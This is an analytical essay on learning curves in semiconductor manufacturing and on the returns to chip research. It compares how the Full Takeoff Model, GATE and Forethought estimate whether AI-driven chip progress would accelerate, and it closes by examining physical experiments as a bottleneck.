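In 1936 Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building a particular model of aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a plant's total output of that model doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, or the learning curve:

unit cost = cost of first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the millionth chip costs $100 to make, the two-millionth costs $80 and the four-millionth costs $64.

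Wright studied better ways to manufacture a fixed design, not new designs, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Later writers have applied Wright's law much more widely. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, uses it to project the cost of magnets and lasers for power plants that nobody has built yet.

When a factory starts making a new chip, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty. With practice, the faulty share can fall below 10%. Raising the yield, the share of chips that work, from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each working chip by almost nine tenths.

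### Learning in memory chips

The chip industry traditionally put its learning rate at 28%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced this figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which had simply compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975.

Irwin and Klenow used better data, with quarterly sales from 1974 to 1992 for 32 companies that made DRAM, a computer's working memory. The data covered seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. No company published its costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from the market price, each company's market share and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price.

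The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across types of chip. A company also learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each of its own, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Since rivals together made far more chips than any one company, a company learned more from their production than from its own.

These rates may include some of the effect of research. Irwin and Klenow could allow for research that a company did before it started making a chip, but had no data on its research spending after that. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve in chips comes from deliberate work to improve yields and cut costs, rather than being a by-product of making more chips.

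The learning rates for individual chip generations are also fragile. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change steadily over time for reasons other than learning, the average rate fell only from 20% to 18%, but the rate fell from 18% to 1% for 1-megabit chips and rose from 19% to 32% for 4-megabit chips. A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds less learning when it accounts for companies making several kinds of chip at once.

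The long-run trend depends most on whether experience with one generation of chips helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect in only two of seven cases. Seven companies entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having made the previous generation, while five experienced companies left it.

If production experience doesn't carry over from one chip generation to the next, it can't explain decades of progress. Yields can't go above 100%, so a factory that raises its yield from 10% to 90% in each generation keeps repeating the same gain. Most of the 88-fold rise in graphics processors' price-performance between 2006 and 2022 must then have come from something other than production experience.

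### Newer evidence from chip foundries

Memory chips are unusually uniform products, and the industry has changed a lot since 1992. Many companies now design chips and pay a foundry, such as TSMC, to make them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024; working paper revised February 2026) studies these foundries using 17,089 responses to a survey of chip designers. The responses give the prices designers paid from 2004 to 2019 for wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries print chips.

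The estimated learning rate is 4.5% if a foundry learns only from its own output of the same technology, 12.4% if it also learns from its output of other technologies, and 22.3% if it learns from foundries in other countries too. The last figure is close to Irwin and Klenow's average.

The middle figure suggests that some experience carries over between generations. In the full model, a foundry learns about a fifth as much from making a wafer with another technology as from making one with the same technology. TSMC's long experience with older chips may therefore have helped it make the newest ones.

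The highest figure is harder to interpret because Goldberg and colleagues infer learning between countries partly from latecomers' prices. For example, when Chinese foundries started making 90-nanometre chips, they charged much less than foundries in Taiwan and Japan, which had been making them for longer. The latecomers may have learned from the leaders' production, but they may also have licensed technology, hired experienced engineers or bought better machines from companies such as ASML. Goldberg and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and say the effect may reflect learning in general rather than learning by doing.

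ASML's machines improve through research, and Bloom and colleagues include equipment makers in their research series. Attributing the full 22.3% to production experience would therefore include some gains that came from research.

Both studies also measure the cost of making a given type of chip or wafer, so their learning rates don't include the gain when a new technology fits twice as many transistors on a wafer. Using these rates to explain the long-run growth of price-performance therefore favors the production explanation.

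### Sahal's observation

It might seem easy to settle the matter by checking whether Wright's law fits the historical data. It does, but so do other explanations.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM and beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was close behind.

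The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If the cost of a technology falls at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, cost follows Wright's law exactly, with b = m/g, whatever made it fall. For example, if cost falls by 10% a year and cumulative production grows by 30%, b is 0.33, which looks like a learning rate of about 21% even if nobody learned anything from production. Nagy and colleagues found that the values of b in their data closely matched this formula, because production of most technologies had grown roughly exponentially.

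None of the rules tested included research spending, so the success of Wright's law isn't evidence against research. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* finds that Sahal's relationship also holds when patents or revenue replace production. The exponent depends on which measure of effort is used.

Davidson's r has the same form as Sahal's b, with research in place of production, so a model based only on production could also fit the same progress. For example, if cumulative production grew by 20% a year and price-performance by 28%, b would be 1.4.

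More years of smooth growth wouldn't help much, just as they don't help to separate λ from β. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that b is easier to estimate when the growth of experience varies a lot from year to year. Such variation is rare because cumulative totals respond slowly to yearly changes.

Lower costs can also raise production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose research alone makes computation 28% cheaper each year, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.8%, the value that Irwin and Klenow assumed for memory chips. If demand also grows by 5% a year for other reasons, sales grow by about 55% a year. Comparing cost with cumulative production would then give a learning rate of about 30%, even though the industry had learned nothing from production.

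### Wartime production as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of production experience on costs from other causes, economists need a case in which production changed sharply for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when the armed forces ordered what they needed largely regardless of price, and production rose steeply and then fell.

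Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this helps. Ford started making it in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped steeply the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is more consistent with an effect of accumulated experience than of large-scale production, but steady improvement over time could also explain it.

To tell those two apart, Lafond and colleagues combined early and late costs for 523 military products, price indices for branches of the War Department, and monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. They then estimated how much costs fell as experience grew, both with and without a steady time trend in the model.

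| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the fall in cost due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Product costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience did reduce costs, but studies that leave out other causes overstate its effect. In two of the three datasets, allowing for a time trend cut b by 44%. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered to a roughly similar degree.

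That split probably doesn't apply to chips. Wartime production experience grew by an average of 3.5% to 20% a month, so even a low learning rate could produce a large fall in cost. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs, whereas chip companies keep introducing new ones. In *Metaprogress functions*, Sahal (1984) distinguishes learning to use existing techniques from learning that creates new ones. The wartime study is mainly evidence about the first kind.

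It also can't separate production experience from research, because Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research for each product. Research may have contributed both to the time trend and to the apparent effect of experience.

### Dividing the credit

A simple way to include both causes is a two-factor learning curve, in which progress depends on cumulative research and cumulative production. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), most studies still use production alone because they lack the data for both. In growth rates, the two-factor version for chips is:

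growth of price-performance = r × growth of research + b × growth of production

In Davidson's figures, price-performance grew by 28% a year and cumulative research by 5.4%. If, for illustration, cumulative chip production grew by 20% a year and b is 0.32 (the value for a 20% learning rate), then production experience contributes 0.32 × 20%, or 6.4 percentage points, of the growth in price-performance. Research contributes the other 21.6 points, so r is 21.6/5.4, or 4.0.

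A typical learning rate lowers r from 5.2 to 4.0. In the simplest model of partial automation, AI would then need to do 25% of chip research, rather than 19%, for progress to accelerate.

For r to fall to 1, production would have to contribute 22.6 points. That requires a b of 1.13, meaning that each doubling of production cuts costs by 54%. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that the economist William Nordhaus puts realistic values of b between 0 and 0.5. Some studies find values above 1, but Nordhaus argues that ignoring other sources of progress can produce such results.

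If we count production in chips, then, experience is a modest correction to r.

### Chips or transistors

The correction is much larger if we count production in transistors. The number of transistors per chip has grown by about 35% a year over the long run, so if the number of chips grows by 20% a year, the total number of transistors grows by about 55%. With b still at 0.32, experience contributes 17.6 points and r is only 1.9.

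The table below gives r for different learning rates. The production growth rates of 20% and 55% are assumptions, not measurements.

| Learning rate | b | r, counting chips | r, counting transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4.5% (one foundry, one technology) | 0.07 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 12.4% (one foundry, all technologies) | 0.19 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 20% (memory chips) | 0.32 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
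| 22.3% (including other countries) | 0.36 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 28% (industry's traditional figure) | 0.47 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

If we count transistors, r falls to 1 at a learning rate of about 25%, which is within the range Irwin and Klenow found for memory. At about 30%, production explains all the progress and r is zero. Whether r is above the threshold can therefore depend on the choice of unit.

The studies of memory chips can't show whether to measure experience in chips or bits. Every chip in a generation holds the same number of bits, so doubling the number of chips also doubles the number of bits, and the learning rate is the same either way. The two units give different results only when we add up production across generations, and Irwin and Klenow mostly found that experience with earlier generations didn't help with later ones.

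Chips, or better still wafers, are preferable to transistors as a measure of production experience because engineers learn about a manufacturing process by running wafers through it and finding out what went wrong. A wafer with twice as many transistors may reveal more about rare defects, but it is still one pass through the factory. Counting transistors also treats a result of research as if it were production experience. If researchers find a way to double the number of transistors on a chip, measured production doubles even though the factory makes no more chips.

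Even if transistors are the right unit, a low r doesn't necessarily prevent self-acceleration. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 1, and factories make the same number of chips each year. If transistors per chip rise in step with price-performance, better chips increase both the supply of AI researchers and the yearly output of transistors. Cumulative research and cumulative production then eventually grow at the same rate, and progress accelerates if r + b is above 1. With a learning rate of 20%, r + b is 2.2. It falls below 1 only if the learning rate is above about 27%.

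### What more researchers can't speed up

If production experience is best measured in wafers, it can't speed up in this way. AI researchers could design a chip in a day, but the factory would still have to make many wafers to gain experience.

Suppose AI doubles the growth of cumulative research from 5.4% to 10.8% a year, while cumulative production keeps growing by 20%. If research caused all past progress, price-performance growth would eventually rise from 28% to 56% a year. It would rise to about 50% if r is 4.0 and b is 0.32, but only to 33% if r is 1 and b is 1.13, because most of the progress would still depend on production.

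Experience also grows more slowly if production stops expanding. After a long period of 20% annual growth, cumulative production equals about five years of current output. If yearly output then stayed constant, cumulative production would grow by only 10% a year after five years and 5% after fifteen. With a 20% learning rate, experience's contribution to price-performance growth would fall from 6.4 percentage points a year to 1.6 over those fifteen years.

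This doesn't change the threshold much. When production is constant, the contribution from experience fades, and progress accelerates only if r itself is above 1. An r of 4.0 is still well above that, but a forecast that used 5.2 would overstate how much faster chips improve when AI does more of the research.

AI might also help factories learn more from each wafer. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* suggests that yields improve because engineers deliberately look for the causes of defects. If so, AI could raise the learning rate by examining the same measurements more thoroughly, though engineers would still need wafers to study. Researchers developing a new process need test wafers too, so some of this limit applies to research as well.

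### Research and production support each other

Separating the effects of research and production experience may be misleading if each depends on the other. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, and a new manufacturing process is worth developing only if the company expects to sell enough chips to recover the cost. Better chips then increase sales.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied this connection in the chemical industry. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, the study found that production experience was most closely linked to lower costs for products that had their own research projects to improve manufacturing. Companies expected to make more of those products, which made the research more worthwhile, so production predicted lower costs largely because it encouraged research.

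If chips work the same way, much of the apparent effect of production is due to research, and r is closer to 5.2 than to 4.0. AI could also weaken the link by making research cheaper, since companies would need smaller sales to justify it.

Other evidence shows that technologies can improve before anyone makes them in large numbers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work by Funk and Magee, who found significant progress before products went on sale, so production experience can't have caused most of that progress.

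But research and production may be complements, with an elasticity of substitution below the 1 that the two-factor formula assumes. If new processes need both good ideas and years of practice in factories, adding millions of AI researchers would soon leave practice as the bottleneck. The historical data can't rule this out, because research and production have grown together for as long as the industry has existed.

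## Values assumed in simulation models of AI takeoff and growth

A simulation of AI progress needs a specific value of r, but the historical evidence supports values from about 2 to 7. Three analyses from 2023 and 2025 start from about 5 but adjust differently for duplicated research, equipment and physical limits. As a result, they disagree about whether chip progress would speed up at all.

### The Full Takeoff Model

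Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* introduces the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation that Epoch AI programmed. In each time step, the model works through the same sequence for chips:

1. Companies and governments spend money on chip research, starting from about $80 billion in 2022.
2. A penalty for duplicated work reduces the effect of larger budgets.
3. The remaining, effective research adds to the cumulative total.
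4. Price-performance rises with that total. In the long run it grows r times as fast as spending, with r starting at 5.2.
5. Factories make chips with the new price-performance, and these join the existing stock.
6. AI developers use the stock to train and run AI systems, which take over part of the research.

Davidson's model assumes that growth in research spending jumps from about 5% to 17% a year once AI's value is clear. The 17% is a judgement based on loosely similar cases. American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Research spending at ASML and NVIDIA grew by 17% and 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%.

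This growth ends when chip research reaches 3% of world output. That was about $2.5 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, more than the world then spent on all research. Chip research hasn't yet grown by 17% a year. The industry's spending rose by only about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

FLOP per dollar responds slowly to this surge. With λ at 1, its annual growth rate reaches 61% after ten years and eventually 88%, at which point it doubles about every nine months.

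The penalty for parallel research lengthens the lag. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two thirds, which lowers growth after ten years to 50% but leaves eventual growth at 88%.

The model also lowers r by the same amount with each tenfold gain in chip price-performance, until r reaches zero at the physical limit. If the limit is a million times the starting level, r falls by 0.87 with each tenfold gain and reaches 1 after about a 70,000-fold improvement. If the limit is only 100 times the starting level, r reaches 1 after about a 40-fold improvement.

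A nearby limit would keep growth far below 88%. With a limit 100,000 times the starting level and λ at two thirds, FLOP per dollar would grow by 36% a year after ten years of the surge and by 30% after twenty.

Davidson nevertheless finds that physical limits make little difference to the model's overall results if they are at or above 10^25 FLOP per dollar, about a million times what an NVIDIA H100 delivers per dollar over ten years. This is probably because AI takes over most of the research within a few years in a typical run, while chips are still far from the limit.

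### Equipment and automation in the model

Chip research also needs equipment, which the Full Takeoff Model gives a fixed 30% weight. AI can take over only the other 70%, so the condition for self-acceleration becomes 0.7 × r > 1. With r at 5.2, 0.7 × r is 3.6. AI would have to do 27% of the thinking work for progress to accelerate, compared with 19% if equipment didn't matter.

The 30% comes from data on research in general, not chip research in particular. In those data, labour accounts for 65% to 90% of costs, depending on how one classifies some of the spending. That range would put the left side between 3.4 and 4.7.

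In the model, AI contributes substantially to research before it does most of the work. Its contribution to the growth of research input is 0.7 × f × the growth of effective computation, where f is the share of the thinking done by AI and effective computation combines more chips, better chips and better software. If effective computation grows by 100% a year, AI contributes as much as the 17% surge in human research once it does about a quarter of the thinking. Most of that growth comes from more chips and better software, so chip research would speed up at this stage even if the chip-technology loop were weak.

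### How much the model's results depend on r

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change the Full Takeoff Model's inputs and summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn values. It also includes what Epoch AI describes as a superficial analysis of which parameters matter most.

Suppose research spending grows by 17% a year for ten years, with λ at 1 and no physical limit. By a simple calculation, FLOP per dollar would then be 37 times its starting level if r is 4.3, 79 times if r is 5.2 and about 390 times if r is 7.1. The result therefore varies about tenfold across Davidson's historical range for r.

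Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive work needs about 10,000 times as much effective computation to train as AI able to do a fifth of it, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as ten or as high as 100 million. Narrowing that range would do more than a better estimate of r to reduce uncertainty about how long the transition will take.

Davidson also tested the effect of AI automation as a whole. In the central scenario, going from AI that could automate a fifth of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes 5 years with feedback from automation and 14 years without it. Across all the scenarios, feedback makes the transition about two and a half times as fast. The test covers software, chip research and chip production together, so it doesn't show how much the chip-technology loop contributes.

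The only direct test of r is for software, not chips. Raising the software value from 1.25 to 2.5 brings fully capable AI forward by about three years.

### GATE's version of the same ratio

*GATE* covers the whole economy. A central planner divides income among consumption, computing equipment, research and other investment. Chip research follows the Jones equation. Hardware efficiency, measured in operations per year per dollar of hardware, initially grows 27.5% a year.

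Hardware improvements affect only newly bought chips, and the existing stock loses 30% of its capacity a year to failures and obsolescence. If spending on chips stayed constant and new chips improved by 28% a year, the chips in use would average about half the price-performance of the newest ones, a lag of a little over two years.

In GATE, AI systems contribute to chip research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. An optional setting makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, as a private company would. This reduces research spending but leaves r unchanged.

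With its default λ of 0.14, GATE has an r of 1.8 rather than Davidson's 5.2. The model also has a physical ceiling, which multiplies the growth rate by:

(log of ceiling − log of current level) / (log of ceiling − log of starting level)

The default ceiling is 10^23 operations per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting level of 10^18. After a 316-fold improvement, chips are halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale and improve half as fast as they would without the ceiling.

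The ceiling slows progress from the first day, since every improvement brings it closer. At the start, this has the same effect as adding 0.087 to β (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 100,000), which more than doubles it, from 0.077 to 0.164. With λ at 0.14, the effective r is then 0.85, so chip progress would slow from the outset even if research spending rose in step with price-performance.

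The low λ is the main reason. GATE lowers λ from 0.4 to account for a shortage of trained engineers and keeps it constant throughout a simulation, even though AI researchers would largely remove that shortage. The default is therefore least suitable for the later years, when AI could do the research. With λ at 0.4, the effective r starts at 2.4, and progress in the chip-technology loop would accelerate until chips came within a factor of about 20 of the ceiling.

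GATE's ceiling may be too high. GATE estimates it from the energy efficiency that silicon chips could reach with 4-bit numbers, but takes the starting level from the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The same source puts the limit for 16-bit numbers about sixteen times lower. Using 16 bits for both would reduce the possible improvement from roughly 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold. But part of the difference is a real gain if AI systems can do most of their work with 4-bit numbers.

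GATE suggests that users set λ between 0.0625 and 1 and β between 0.01 and 1, which allows any r from 0.06 to 100. Historical data rule out most of these combinations, so random draws of λ and β should be positively correlated.

The table shows how fast FLOP per dollar would grow in each model if growth in research spending rose from 5% to 17% a year and AI did none of the research. The figures follow from the models' equations, but neither source publishes this comparison.

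| Model and settings | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, λ = 1, no limit | 61% | 82% |
| Full Takeoff Model, λ = 2/3, no limit | 50% | 71% |
| Full Takeoff Model, λ = 2/3, limit at 100,000 times | 36% | 30% |
| GATE, λ = 0.4 | 32% | 31% |
| GATE, default λ = 0.14 | 23% | 19% |

With GATE's default values, progress slows even though research spending grows more than three times as fast as before. With λ at 0.4, GATE's results are similar to those of the Full Takeoff Model with the same limit, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the assumption about how much research labour an extra dollar buys. GATE gives no data on chips for this assumption.

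### Forethought's chain of adjustments

Forethought starts with Davidson's r of about 5 and adjusts it first to 3, then to 6, and finally to 4. It uses the result, rather than a simulation, to judge whether the chip-technology loop would accelerate on its own.

Only the starting value comes directly from chip data. Reducing it to 3 assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of research inputs, and Davidson's 70% would give 3.5. Multiplying by either share implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and other research inputs.

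The doubling to 6, which allows for more capable AI, is a judgement. Strictly speaking, it changes how much research the better chips can do, not r itself, because the same research still produces the same improvement in chips. If doubling price-performance doubles both the number of AI researchers and the productivity of each, total research input quadruples.

Doubling the productivity of each AI researcher is a demanding requirement. By a common rule for training language models, which Davidson also uses, a model trained with 100 times as much computation needs about 10 times as much computation to run. A company with twice the computation can then train a model that needs about 1.4 times as much to run, so it can run only about 1.4 times as many copies. For total research to quadruple, each copy has to do about 2.8 times as much useful work.

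Developers could instead train a model of the same size for longer and run twice as many copies, so each copy would need to be only twice as productive. Even so, a hundredfold increase in training computation would have to make each AI researcher about 100 times as productive. This might happen while AI is gaining new abilities, but it seems less likely once systems can already do all the work of a chip engineer.

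The Full Takeoff Model includes no such bonus once AI does all the research. After allowing for equipment, its comparable figure is 3.6, well below Forethought's 6.

The cut from 6 to 4, which allows for falling returns, is also a judgement, but Davidson's historical figures give it some support. They fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade, a slightly larger proportional drop than the cut. However, data since 2022 show no sign of a further decline.

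The size of this cut depends on when AI takes over chip research. Under the Full Takeoff Model's rule, with a limit a million times the current level, r falls by a third after a hundredfold improvement in chips. At growth rates of 28% to 40% a year, that takes 12 to 16 years. If AI could do that research sooner, a cut of a third would be too large.

Finally, Forethought lowers its estimate of r again, in deference to experts who think current chip technology is approaching its limits. It doesn't say by how much, only that r still seems likely to be well above 1. In a companion piece, Forethought estimates that current kinds of chip could improve about 100-fold, and that new kinds could improve about a million-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might allow further improvement.

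If the 100-fold limit applied, ordinary progress would bring r down to 1 in about 9 to 13 years under the Full Takeoff Model's rule. AI might then take over chip research just as the loop became too weak to accelerate.

The last two cuts may overlap, since improvements get harder to find partly because chips are approaching physical limits. The Full Takeoff Model makes a single adjustment for both.

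Without the doubling step, the value would be 2 before the final, unquantified cut, and a cut of more than half would bring it below 1.

### From a value of 4 to a 65% chance

Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate on its own. The estimate excludes human obstacles such as regulation, so the overall chance is lower. Forethought's estimate for software and chip technology together is 75%.

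A 65% chance seems low for a value that starts at 4 and stays comfortably above 1. Forethought doesn't give a range for chips, but for software it cites a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, or about a factor of three either way. If a range of the same proportions around the chip estimate has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and errors by a given factor are equally likely in either direction, a central estimate of 4 would mean a 98% chance of acceleration. A 65% chance would correspond to a central estimate of only about 1.3.

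On this reading, the final cut for physical limits lowers the value from 4 to 1.3, the largest reduction in the chain. Alternatively, the 65% may reflect much greater uncertainty than the software range does, including doubts about whether the whole approach is right. With a central estimate of 4, this would require a one-in-six chance that the value is below about 0.1.

The doubling step affects the chance of acceleration even more than it does the central estimate. With the same uncertainty and the same final cut, leaving it out would lower the central estimate to about 0.65 and the chance of acceleration to about 25%. Forethought acknowledges that the loops for chip technology and chip production would both be weaker if extra computation doesn't produce extra intelligence.

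### One source for the research data

The table below gives the source of each value. It includes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Davidson extended, as an example of a model that treats chip progress as an outside trend.

| Model | Starting r | After adjustments | Source of the starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | 5.2 | 3.6 with equipment fixed, falling towards 0 near physical limits | Research spending from Bloom and colleagues, extended after 2015; chip data from Epoch AI |
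| GATE (2025) | 5.2 | 1.8 per dollar, or 0.85 at the start with the ceiling | Davidson |
| Forethought (2025) | About 5 | About 4, then an unquantified cut | Davidson |
| Cotra (2020) | None | Not applicable | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it nears a maximum |

In Cotra's forecast, the amount of research doesn't affect how fast chips improve. FLOP per dollar rises about 16-fold in ten years whether AI does none of the research or all of it. Such a forecast may work well while humans do most of the research, but it rules out a chip-technology loop by assumption.

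The other three models also use Davidson's measurement of how price-performance responds to research, so their starting values of about 5 are not additional evidence for that figure. The adjustments are more independent, but few rest on data about chips.

An error in the shared data would affect all three values. For example, using the broader count of chip research lowers the starting value from 5.2 to 3.8. The Full Takeoff Model's 3.6 then becomes 2.7, and GATE's 1.8 becomes 1.3 before its ceiling takes effect. Forethought's 4 becomes 3, or 1.5 without the doubling step, before its cut for physical limits.

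## Physical experiments as a limit on automated chip research

Forethought's estimate of 3 and the Full Takeoff Model's 3.6 both come from multiplying r by the share of chip research that consists of thinking. That calculation assumes extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. If it can't, AI researchers will eventually have to wait for experiments, and progress will stop accelerating even if r has been 5 in the past.

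### What chip research needs besides thought

A manufacturing process for advanced chips is a recipe with a thousand or more steps, which deposit, pattern, etch and clean thin layers of material on a silicon wafer. Engineers can't work out the recipe from theory alone. A change to one step often upsets others, and a flaw a few atoms across can ruin a chip. So they make test wafers, measure them, adjust the recipe and try again. This takes several kinds of equipment:

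- Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. ASML's newest model costs more than $350 million.
- Measurement tools, such as electron microscopes, check the size of each feature and look for defects.
- Pilot lines are small factories that run the whole process before a company commits a large one to it. The NanoIC pilot line at imec, a Belgian research centre, has a budget of €2.5 billion.
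- Reliability tests run chips hot and at high voltage, so that years of wear happen in weeks. One standard test lasts 1,000 hours at 125°C.

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, a wafer typically spends about 12 weeks in the factory, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. An engineer who needs to see finished chips before choosing the next change therefore gets between two and four rounds a year. Companies save time by moving research wafers to the front of the queue. They also run "short loops", which include only the few steps under study, but these can't show how a change affects the finished chip.

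### From idea to production

Fin-shaped transistors took about 14 years to get from the laboratory to the market. A team led by Chenming Hu at the University of California, Berkeley, published early versions in 1998 and 1999. Intel described its own version in 2002, announced in 2011 that it was ready for mass production, and sold the first processors with these transistors in 2012. TSMC's first process to use them reached high-volume production in 2015.

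Experiments didn't take up all of that time. Flat transistors kept improving through most of the 2000s, so Intel had little reason to switch sooner, and the minimum time for such a change could be much shorter. But even though TSMC knew by 2011 that fins worked, it still had to develop its own process for making them.

In chip design, by contrast, engineers describe in code what the circuits should do, software turns the code into a layout, and simulators check the result. An AI system could try thousands of layouts in the time it takes to make one wafer.

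Every chip design eventually has to go through a factory. In a 2024 survey by Siemens, which sells design software, only 14% of chip projects got a working chip at the first attempt. A failure can add months, because the company has to correct the design and then wait for new wafers. AI could reduce these delays without new equipment by catching more mistakes before manufacturing starts.

Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than AI software, partly because hardware experiments are physical, which makes it harder to give an AI system automatic feedback. Much of the expertise also passes from master to apprentice inside chip companies, so AI developers have little training data on it.

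### How research budgets divide

Forethought assumes a cognitive share of 60% without measuring it. American survey data provide a rough check. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, found that staff accounted for 66% of research costs at chip manufacturers in 2021 and 58% at companies that make chipmaking machines. The table below gives 2022 shares, calculated from the dollar amounts in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*.

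| Type of cost | Chip manufacturers | Makers of chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, including shares and temporary workers | 63% | 57% |
| Materials and supplies | 10% | 12% |
| Depreciation of buildings and equipment | 6% | 7% |
| Leases and minor equipment | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 20% | 22% |

Across both industries, staff made up 62% of about $53 billion in research costs, very close to Forethought's 60%.

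But research staff include technicians as well as researchers. In 2021, researchers made up 86% of research staff at chip manufacturers and 57% at machine makers, while technicians made up 11% and 43%. If everyone cost the same to employ, researchers would account for about 54% of research costs at chip manufacturers and a third at machine makers. The true figures are probably higher, since researchers usually earn more than technicians. However, some researchers spend much of their time running experiments, so not all of their cost is for thinking.

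If all of the "other" costs were for work that AI could do, such as outside expertise, the cognitive share at chip manufacturers would rise to about 83%.

The table also understates spending on equipment. NCSES's *Research and Development* explains that research costs include depreciation, which spreads the price of equipment over its life, but not the purchases themselves. Chip manufacturers spent $5.0 billion on buildings, equipment and software for research in 2021, nearly two thirds of it on machinery. Replacing the 2022 depreciation figure with the $5.0 billion would lower the staff share from 63% to 60%.

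The survey covers only research in the United States. TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, and both work on manufacturing, which needs more equipment than design does. The worldwide cognitive share could therefore be lower, perhaps around 50%.

### If inputs combine with fixed weights

Let L be the amount of thinking, E the number of experiments and s the cognitive share. The simplest way to combine them is:

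research input = L^s × E^(1−s)

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. With E held fixed, doubling L multiplies research input by 2^s. Each doubling of research input eventually produces r doublings of price-performance, so each doubling of thinking produces s × r. Progress in a fully automated loop accelerates if:

s × r > 1

With r at 5, any cognitive share above 20% is enough. Even the one-third share for machine makers makes s × r about 1.6.

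Acceleration is slower than if AI could supply everything. With λ at 1, β at 0.2 and s at 0.6, each doubling of price-performance takes 76% as long as the one before, compared with 57% when s is 1.

Under this formula, a rough estimate of the cognitive share is enough. But the formula also implies that a chip company could give up 99.9% of its experiments and make up for the loss with 100 times as much thinking. That is hard to believe, since a process engineer would probably still need to test whether a new material cracks.

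### If experiments become the bottleneck

Now suppose that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If L and E both start at 1 and thinking has a weight of 60%, the formula becomes:

research input = 1 / (0.6/L + 0.4/E)

With E fixed at 1, 0.6/L approaches zero as thinking (L) increases, which leaves 1/0.4, or 2.5. Unlimited AI labour can therefore raise research input at most 2.5-fold.

The same arithmetic applies to a project that spends 60% of its time on thinking and 40% on waiting for experiments. If the thinking took no time, the project would finish in 40% of the original time, or 2.5 times as fast.

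For any elasticity σ below 1, the maximum is:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Acceleration stops well before research input reaches this maximum. A 1% rise in thinking raises research input by a fraction of 1% equal to thinking's current weight, which is (0.6/L) / (0.6/L + 0.4) when σ is 0.5. That weight starts at 60% and falls to 20% when L reaches 6, at which point research input has only doubled. Beyond that point, a loop with an r of 5 no longer passes the threshold.

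The table gives the results for other elasticities, with a cognitive share of 60%, a fixed number of experiments, λ at 1 and β at 0.2. The last column measures AI labour against the human workforce it replaces.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum rise in research input | AI labour at which acceleration stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 6 times |
| 0.7 | 8.5-fold | 65 times |
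| 0.8 | 39-fold | 1,300 times |
| 1 | No limit | Never |

If AI labour starts equal to the human workforce and then grows in proportion to price-performance, progress accelerates for about two and a half doublings with an elasticity of 0.5, and for about ten with 0.8. If AI companies can supply ten times the human workforce from the start, an elasticity of 0.5 means the pace of research jumps once, to about 2.2 times the old rate, and then slows.

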